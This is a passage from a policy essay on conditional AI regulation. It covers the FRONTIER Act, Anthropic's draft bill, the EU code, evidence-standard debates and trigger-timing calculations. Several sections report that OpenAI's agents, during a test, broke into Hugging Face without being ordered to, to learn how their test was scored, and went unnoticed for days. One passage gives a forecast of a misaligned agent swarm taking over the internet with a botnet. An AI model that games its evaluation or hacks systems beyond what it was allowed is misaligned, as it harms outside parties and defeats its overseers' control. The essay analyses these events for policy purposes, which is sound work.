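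The suspension shows that a government can act quickly without an agreed trigger. The administration acted even though its own Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But because the administration stated no trigger, other developers could not learn what to avoid, and outsiders could not check whether the danger had passed when access resumed.

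The FRONTIER Act would fix some of this. An order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public would learn less, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not preliminary ones, and an 18-day suspension could end before a final order existed. If the Secretary lifted the order early, the reasons would have to be public.

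The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would not necessarily have prevented the June suspension, because it might not have applied if officials had said they were protecting a technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic's draft seems to go further, since Reuters reports that it would prohibit any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a clause after the June suspension, but other developers would benefit too.

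### How each rule would have handled the attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a hard case for these rules. It was a real cyberattack that no person had ordered, which is close to what the bills describe, but its known damage was far below $1 billion. It also happened during a test, before any decision about release. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

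Before the attack, none of the three rules would clearly have stopped the test. An evaluator under the FRONTIER Act could have examined OpenAI's internal testing and criticised the way it isolated its agents. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so there was evidence to find. But a weakness in a test environment would hardly have looked like an imminent risk of mass casualties, so the evaluator would probably have recommended repairs rather than referring the matter to the Secretary. An evaluator under Anthropic's draft would have been in a similar position. The EU's code calls for developers to assess risks before release, but OpenAI would have done the assessment itself, and it is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

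The timing would also have been a problem. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act the day it was introduced, and officials had then taken all the time it gives them to write the rules, OpenAI would not have had to hire an evaluator until early 2028. The emergency powers have no such delay.

**During the attack**, no official could have used any of these powers, because nobody knew that OpenAI's agents were involved. OpenAI itself did not know for another week. The monitoring duty that OpenAI later proposed for SB 53 would do more at this stage than any of the three rules, because an order to stop a model only helps if someone notices in time.

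**After the attack**, the rules differ a great deal. The FRONTIER Act requires a report on any "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, but agents that break into another company during a test should fit it. OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe a loss of control had occurred. If that was on 20 July, the report would have been due by 23 July. Commerce could then have ordered a special assessment of OpenAI by an evaluator that OpenAI had hired and the government had licensed.

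An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The trigger is the risk of $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would not have needed to show that the attack itself did that much. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, correctly observes that no incident disclosed so far has caused that much damage or widespread deaths. The Secretary could still have argued that a system that had just organised a break-in might do worse the next time. OpenAI could have replied that the agents had attacked one company to learn how their test was scored, and that it had since contained them. Because a preliminary determination is enough for a 45-day order, the Secretary might well have won at first. OpenAI's voluntary pauses in August would then have made a longer order difficult to defend.

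Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to make this argument to a judge before it could stop the model. The company's June framework, on which the draft is based, would also require a report on a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, and would allow 15 days to file it. If the draft uses the same definition, it has the same gap that left the attack outside SB 53.

The EU's code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, which would have given OpenAI until about 25 July. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty, but from 2 August it could have demanded documents and tested the model. It could also have acted without showing that anyone was likely to die.

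The case suggests that a low threshold for reporting and investigation is more useful than a precise threshold for shutdown. CFO Dive reports that Trahan responded to the attack and to similar breaches at Anthropic by calling for hearings, because "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". Her own bill would have helped officials more than hearings, mainly through its reporting rules rather than the emergency orders that attracted most of the attention.

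### Proposals for a treaty and a ban

A national law does not bind developers elsewhere, so some people want governments to agree on a shared trigger. In a 2025 review of proposals for international agreements, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set out a "conditional AI safety treaty". Countries would agree on a computing threshold above which a model needs close oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and their developers, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

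Computing power would only trigger the audits, and the pause would depend on what the auditors found. The treaty would go further than any of the bills by giving the decision to a body outside the developer's own country. This is also its main weakness, because few official evaluation bodies can act on their findings even at home, and a government that expects to lead in AI has little reason to let foreign experts stop its companies. The proposal also leaves the auditors to define "unacceptable", and people who disagree about the risk would disagree about that definition too.

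The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause the training of advanced models at once, without waiting for evidence of a particular capability. Training could resume only when a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard, the bill would also ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The Senate and House versions were both in committee that autumn.

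### The argument between Habryka and Karnofsky

In a 2026 online exchange, Oliver Habryka and Holden Karnofsky disagreed about whether years of work on if-then commitments had helped produce any regulation. Habryka argued that nobody had worked out how to connect a capability test to a legal consequence, which he took to be the point of the idea. He had seen no convincing proposal for such a law, and thought computing thresholds were the only kind of threshold that had ever had much chance of becoming policy.

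He also thought the effort had displaced better work, because people who could have spent 2024 and 2025 telling policymakers directly that AI might kill everyone had been building tests and company policies. He wanted more work on measures that slow AI development now, such as legal liability for harm, limits on new data centres and taxes on AI chips. He considered the EU's AI Act closer to this kind of direct regulation, because its duties apply to every leading developer as soon as the law takes effect.

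Karnofsky replied that attempts to slow AI had made almost no progress, while rules based on testing and safeguards had advanced. He cited SB 53 and the EU's code, which both contain significant elements of the company frameworks he had helped design. He admitted that political will to slow AI had been much weaker than he had hoped, and that some of the project's founding hopes now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence was an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause. He also doubted that a pause in 2023 would have been wise, because it would have reduced risk only a little and denied researchers chances to study more capable models.

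There is little evidence on whether if-then commitments displaced direct advocacy. Habryka first claimed that most of the field's safety effort had gone into these commitments. He retreated somewhat after Karnofsky objected, estimating that Anthropic's policy was responsible for perhaps 15% to 20% of the company's work. Nobody can observe how much direct advocacy would have achieved in those years. The nearest example is SB 1047, which Habryka cites for its liability rules, but Newsom vetoed it.

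Events in the autumn of 2026 slightly strengthened Habryka's case. Associated Press reports that 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, and that a new group had started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. Some Republicans have backed proposals to slow development. But these events followed a summer of incidents, which may explain them better than direct advocacy does. No government has yet enacted a pause.

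Habryka is right that SB 53 attaches no consequences to a test result except those the developer has chosen. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. That supports Karnofsky's claim that the idea has spread, but it does not show that legislators are willing to decide for themselves what must happen when a model crosses a threshold.

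The FRONTIER Act is a better reply to Habryka than either of Karnofsky's examples. It sets out the steps from an evaluator's conclusion to a referral, a temporary order, a hearing and a longer order. The process depends on an expert's judgement, and no test score automatically leads to a shutdown. This is probably better than relying on a fixed score, because tests have become obsolete so quickly that a benchmark written into a statute in 2024 would have been useless by 2026. But the bill has not left committee, so it shows only that such a process can be drafted.

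The EU is the only one of these governments with such a power in force. Its power to withdraw a model comes from a statute that Habryka considers direct regulation, and the capability tiers in its code come from the company frameworks that Karnofsky defends. The Commission can now enforce the law behind those tiers.

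## Whether conditional proposals concede too much to the demand for observed harm

Habryka complained that if-then commitments had displaced plainer arguments for slowing AI. A related worry is that proposing a conditional rule means agreeing to wait for evidence, and so conceding to people who want to see harm before acting. How far this is true depends on the rule, because its supporters can concede on four separate points.

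### Four things a proposal can concede

A conditional proposal can give ground to the demand for observed harm by limiting which evidence counts. People who will act only on harm that has already happened exclude near misses, test results and forecasts. A capability threshold allows action on test results but still not on forecasts.

A proposal can also concede the burden of proof by letting developers carry on as usual while the evidence is missing, rather than requiring precautions from the start. And it can let the response come late, perhaps after the damage has begun.

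A proposal can be strict on one point and lenient on another. For example, a law might accept test results as evidence, which people worried about AI would welcome, but still make the government prove its case while the model stays on sale. The table compares three designs with a policy of waiting for harm.

| | Evidence that counts | Who must make the case | What developers may do meanwhile | When the response comes |
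|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Test results | The developer, if it must rule the ability out; otherwise whoever is worried | Train and release models below the threshold | Before the danger, if the buffer is big enough |
| Disclosure duty | None needed for the duty itself | Whoever later wants limits | Almost anything, if they report it | After lawmakers have read the reports and passed another law |
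| Imminent-harm trigger | Signs that a disaster is close | The government | Almost anything, until someone orders them to stop | Shortly before the disaster, at best |
| Waiting for observed harm | Damage | Whoever wants limits | Anything existing law allows | After the damage |

Among supporters of conditional proposals, those who favor a capability trigger concede the least about when to act. They still give up the right to act on a forecast alone, which is a real loss for anyone who expects the tests to miss the danger. How much they concede on the burden of proof depends on the wording. Anthropic, for example, took on that burden when it promised safeguards unless it could show that a model was well below the threshold.

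A disclosure duty can be justified without evidence that AI is dangerous, so even doubters can vote for it. In exchange, its supporters concede nearly all rules on how developers behave. A law's definitions can also bring back the demand for observed harm. Under SB 53, for example, most incidents count only if someone is hurt.

An imminent-harm trigger, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, concedes almost everything to the demand for observed harm except the requirement that the harm has already happened. A model in the grey zone would rarely meet the standard, because nobody could show that a disaster was close. If someone could show it, the government would have very little time left to act.

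### The argument from tobacco and fossil fuels

In a February 2025 paper, Casper and colleagues argued against a loose coalition of politicians, academics and investors who wanted strong evidence before any costly regulation. They did not attack if-then commitments, and some of their premises bear on conditional rules more than others.

The historical premise is that industries facing regulation have used the demand for evidence to delay it. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the source of three quotations. The first is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The second is from the 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, and the third is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The quotations are hard to tell apart. S. J. Green, a former head of research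 at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

This shows that people can use a demand for evidence as a tactic, but not that everyone who makes the demand does so, or that they are wrong. Tobacco companies disputed harms that researchers had already documented, and oil companies had internal reports that anticipated severe damage. Nobody is known to hold equivalent proof of an AI catastrophe. In *Smokescreen*, a popular version of the argument, Hiscott (2025) admits that the cases also differ because some AI leaders publicise the risks of their own products. Her cynical explanation is that they want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. The comparison with tobacco and oil is strongest on who controls the evidence, since AI companies know much more about their models than outsiders do.

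The next premise is that the evidence is skewed even when nobody acts in bad faith. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases. Past success also misleads people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings.

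Casper and colleagues add that the researchers are unrepresentative, since they come from a few countries and are often paid by the industry. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. That is a good reason to look for bias, though taking a grant once does not show that a professor's findings are wrong.

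Capability triggers correct some of these biases. Evaluators look for a dangerous ability before any accident, so they do not have to rely on a good safety record as the shuttle engineers did. But a trigger needs a test, so triggers favour testable risks. Developers have written thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not for the caste and religious bias that Hiscott describes in models used in India. Karnofsky would reply that if-then commitments were never meant for harms of that kind. That is fair, but a government that adopts only capability triggers will still neglect harms that are hard to measure.

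The strongest premise is that if lawmakers refuse to require tests and reports until they have evidence of danger, they may never get the evidence those rules would produce. Lawyers advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could later use the document in court. A company that has no duty to look for a danger therefore has some reason not to. This fits Ho and Berg's finding that several developers had published nothing about testing for biological risk.

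### Rules about process and rules about substance

Casper and colleagues conclude from these premises that the lack of evidence is a reason to pass some rules now. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation.

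They propose 15 goals, all concerned with process and none tied to a particular risk:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI and keep a register of the most advanced models.
- Developers would document each model's intended uses, their own and outsiders' risk assessments, their plans to reduce risk, how people use the model after release, their security, their computing resources and any shutdown procedures.
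- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and officials would see them in full. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals. The United States and the United Kingdom had each met one, by having an official AI institute. SB 53 has since covered several others for large developers in California, including incident reports and whistleblower protection.

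They accept that these rules would place some burden on developers, but point out that the leading companies had already promised to do many of the same things. They also respond to the fear that paperwork will lead to stricter rules, arguing that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. This won't reassure someone who thinks policymakers will misread the information, but the same objection would apply to any evidence.

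Casper and colleagues also concede that limited scientific understanding "can be a legitimate (but not necessarily decisive) argument" for postponing substantive regulation. So their paper gives a strong reason to object when a government waits for evidence before requiring disclosure, but a much weaker reason to object to a capability trigger, which postpones a limit on conduct but requires testing from the start. Critics who think any agreement to wait concedes too much go further than Casper and colleagues do.

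### What the advocates of evidence proposed

The academic proposal that they criticised most came out on 24 September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on a high standard of evidence. The 17 signatories included Fei-Fei Li, who soon afterwards helped lead the work on *The California Report*. The signatories placed themselves between supporters of strong regulation against extreme risks and opponents of any regulation.

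The evidence they wanted included more than observed harm. They called for laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of misuse after release, and early warnings before models crossed "predefined red lines". They also proposed a blueprint matching conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with possible policy responses. They sought the same compromise that Karnofsky was promoting that month, but with governments and researchers in place of companies.

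Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a taxonomy of policies, and the blueprint. Casper and colleagues replied that these were easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". An existing database of AI risks arguably met the first milestone, so nobody could tell when the conditions for action had been met. Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties, among them a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies.

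Readers should have known about the ties, so the complaint about disclosure is justified. But the group's later work counts against the suspicion that it mainly wanted delay. In July 2025 all 17 published a new version with Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had worked on *The California Report*. This time they acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited calls for evidence. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to officials. That would presumably include Meta, where one of the group worked part-time. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, whom companies can ban for attacking a model to test its safeguards.

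The group still favoured conditional responses in 2025, noting that governments already use if-then protocols in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. But it did not, in either year, name a capability, a test or an official who would act on the result. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to specifying these than anything the group produced.

The two camps now disagree very little about disclosure. In 2024 the advocates of evidence wanted more study of transparency requirements, and by 2025 they wanted the requirements adopted. They still disagree about rules of thumb. Bommasani and colleagues objected that nobody had solid evidence for the computing thresholds in US and EU policy. Casper and colleagues would use such thresholds anyway for process rules, because the worst result of a badly placed one is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They seem right about a register of models, but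 a ban on release that relied on the same threshold would be much harder to defend.

The deeper disagreement is about limits on developers' conduct when the evidence stays inconclusive for years. A high evidentiary standard then favours the developer. Casper and colleagues argue only that weak evidence should not automatically decide the matter in the developer's favour, not that the developer should lose. Neither side has specified how much evidence would be enough, which a capability threshold is supposed to do.

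### The demand to show marginal risk

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should leave their existing rules for computer systems alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI. He thinks earlier alarms were mistaken. In 2019, people called OpenAI's language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security threats. Others feared that deepfakes would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of it. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he told a Senate forum that people often predict the end of humanity with "minimal or no data".

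Fortune (2024) reports that he told a conference in December 2024 that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not be the one driving the debate, though he had been doing so over SB 1047.

Casado attributes the marginal-risk approach to leading academics, but he defines marginal risk differently. Bommasani and colleagues define it as the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI doubled the number of successful online frauds, the academics would count the extra frauds as marginal risk, but Casado's definition might exclude them because fraud is an old problem. The academics also want governments to require disclosure so that researchers can measure marginal risk. Casado wants research on it too, but he would wait for the results before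 adding any new rules, including rules that might help the research.

The academic version of the demand is reasonable, and researchers can sometimes meet it. Hong and colleagues did so in a laboratory trial that compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. But the result was too imprecise to settle the question, and it was published about half a year after the trial ended. If a government waits for a clear measurement before adding rules, developers will have replaced the tested models by the time it has one.

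Casado's examples also support less than he suggests. A false alarm about GPT-2 is a reason to trust the people who raised it a little less, but it is not evidence about what a different model can do seven years later. The attack on Hugging Face arguably meets his own definition of marginal risk, since search engines do not break into other companies without being asked. A conditional rule handles such a case better than his standard because no one would have to settle beforehand whether the next alarm was true.

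### How early a trigger has to be

Whether a trigger concedes too much on timing depends on how quickly AI abilities grow and how long the response takes. The following calculation uses round numbers to illustrate this and is not a forecast.

Suppose that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete with 50% reliability doubles every four months, close to the pace that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026. Suppose also that a system becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and that new rules take 18 months to write, pass and put into effect.

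The length of the tasks that systems can handle doubles 4.5 times in 18 months, which multiplies it by about 23. For the rules to be working when the danger starts, at tasks of 160 hours (a month's work), the trigger must come when systems can handle tasks of 160 ÷ 23, or about 7 hours (a day's work). If lawmakers waited until systems reached 160 hours, the rules would take effect when systems could handle tasks of about 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work.

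Few sceptics would accept 7 hours as a trigger, because a system at that level is harmless by assumption. To defend it, supporters would have to argue that growth will continue at the same pace, that danger begins near 160 hours, and that the rules will take 18 months. The first two claims are forecasts about AI, and the trigger was supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary.

If these forecasts are wrong, the rules could arrive months early or late. If danger began at 40 hours, systems would get there 10 months after reaching 7 hours, and the rules would be 8 months late. If it began at 640 hours, the rules would arrive 8 months before they were needed. If the doubling time fell to three months, systems would go from 7 hours to 160 in about 13 months, and the rules would be more than 4 months late.

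Shortening the response is the best way out, because a faster response allows a later trigger.

| Time from trigger to working rules | Doublings in that time | Where the trigger must sit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 95 hours |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 57 hours |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 7 hours |
| 24 months | 6 | 2.5 hours |

If a legislature passes the rule in advance and leaves only the last three months of preparation for after the trigger, the trigger can be set at 95 hours. It still depends on a guess about where danger begins, but the guess concerns systems within one doubling of that point, and evaluators can learn something useful by testing them. Setting the response in law beforehand therefore concedes much less to the sceptics than collecting evidence and legislating afterwards, even if both plans use the same test.

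The weak point is that the safeguards may also take a long time to build. Officials can sign an order in a day, but Anthropic's leaders thought security against state-backed thieves might take years. For safeguards like that, the early rows of the table do not apply, however well the law is drafted. Developers would have to start work based on a forecast or accept a long pause later.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the same point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares politics to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

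### The calls to slow down without a trigger

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) asked for action without waiting for a threshold. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

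Amodei accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. He worried that, within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument thus combined an incident without serious harm and a forecast, and people who demand observed harm usually reject both as evidence.

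Anthropic's CEO proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* contrasts the proposal with the company's earlier approach, in which stricter safeguards applied only after a model reached a threshold. Under the new proposal, the industry would manage its overall pace.

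Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong. He believed that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. That is still a judgement about when evidence is good enough, but he made it himself, after the fact, with no threshold agreed beforehand.

Other AI leaders welcomed the proposal, but governments did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary by Alberto. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes policymakers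 around the world as stuck on how to balance safety and innovation.

Governments were more receptive to the parts of the plan that would produce evidence. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by November the White House had brokered a voluntary accord that encouraged steps similar to the plan's outside evaluators, and the United States had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Officials would not accept a slowdown based on a forecast, but within weeks they accepted ways of finding out more. Casper and colleagues would predict roughly this split between process and substance.

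The November essay went further. On the day the essay appeared, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company moved the first stage of training its next main model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. It was partial, since smaller research projects continued.

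He also proposed legislation that would require developers to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and would let regulators block a model that they found too dangerous. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day wait to itself.

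A fixed waiting period concedes nothing to the demand for observed harm, because it applies to every powerful new model whether or not a test has found anything. Nobody has to argue about whether a threshold has been crossed, but someone who doubts the risk has to accept the delay every time. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress the month before, under which the government could stop a model only for an imminent disaster. Anthropic may have seen the bill as what Congress would pass and the essay as what it should pass. But a legislator who read both could not easily tell how much evidence Anthropic thought the government should need.

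Reactions to the second essay were cooler. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, said "laws are better" than blog posts. Asking for action without a trigger therefore satisfied neither the people who demand more evidence nor those who want development to stop.

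### What experts gain and lose in standing

Conditional proposals may also change how far policymakers trust the experts who make them. A sceptical official has no way to check an expert's claim that AI may end humanity. But if the expert says that a model with a certain ability would let novices make weapons, names the test for that ability, and says which safeguards would be needed, sceptics can run the test or challenge what it means without having to trust the expert's instincts or motives.

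Checkable claims can turn out to be wrong. Experts and forecasters, for example, overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The mistake was embarrassing, but it was limited to one number about one group of models, and the forecasters can correct it. Over time, officials would learn whom to believe from a record of such predictions, as long as someone checked them against the results and published the misses.

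Experts risk more when a trigger fires and no harm follows, because sceptics can say that the safeguards were never needed. Early triggers make this worse. In the illustration above, the 7-hour trigger would fire 18 months before any dangerous system existed, and sceptics could correctly say throughout that nothing had happened. After several such episodes, officials might ignore a warning of real danger.

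People who raise an alarm can have it held against them years later, as happened with GPT-2. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and concludes that the failure of earlier predictions should make Americans demand evidence now. By the column's own account, OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, so the company had not made the claim that the column rebuts by remarking that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization". But people remember vague warnings this way. If OpenAI had stated what misuse it expected, by when, and what would make it release the model, readers could have judged the warning by those criteria.

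A trigger can also be met and ignored, or a developer can drop its promise before then, as Anthropic did with its duty to pause. Experts who had presented such promises as binding lost credibility with Habryka and others, who were already worried about AI risk. If no one is bound to respond to a trigger, experts can therefore lose the trust of their allies as well as that of the sceptics.

Amodei's interests matter too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting AI companies police themselves. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. UA.News reports that it did so on 19 November, less than two weeks before the second essay, and raised $81.3 billion. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere, and delaying a major model puts his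 company at some disadvantage. Still, a rule that relies on an independent evaluator's test requires less public trust in him than an essay does.

The best recent data on experts and regulators concern a related question. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

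Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. The criticism has some merit, but trade associations cited legal and government sources much more often than the businesses they represent, so businesses may be leaving that work to their associations. The number of citations also doesn't show whether a comment is correct, and the researchers did not examine what each citation was for. They also left out attachments after the first, where a company might put its data.

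The most important limitation for the question of standing is that Tran and colleagues counted what people sent but could not observe what regulators did with it. Other research they cite gives mixed hints. In a survey, 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency may cite an expert and still do what it had planned.

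No study has measured whether experts gain or lose standing with policymakers by making conditional claims instead of direct warnings. A researcher could, for instance, show officials the same warning with and without a trigger, ask how much they trust its author, and ask again after a false alarm. For now, both sides argue from cases like GPT-2 and Amodei's essays, but neither of those warnings included a trigger.
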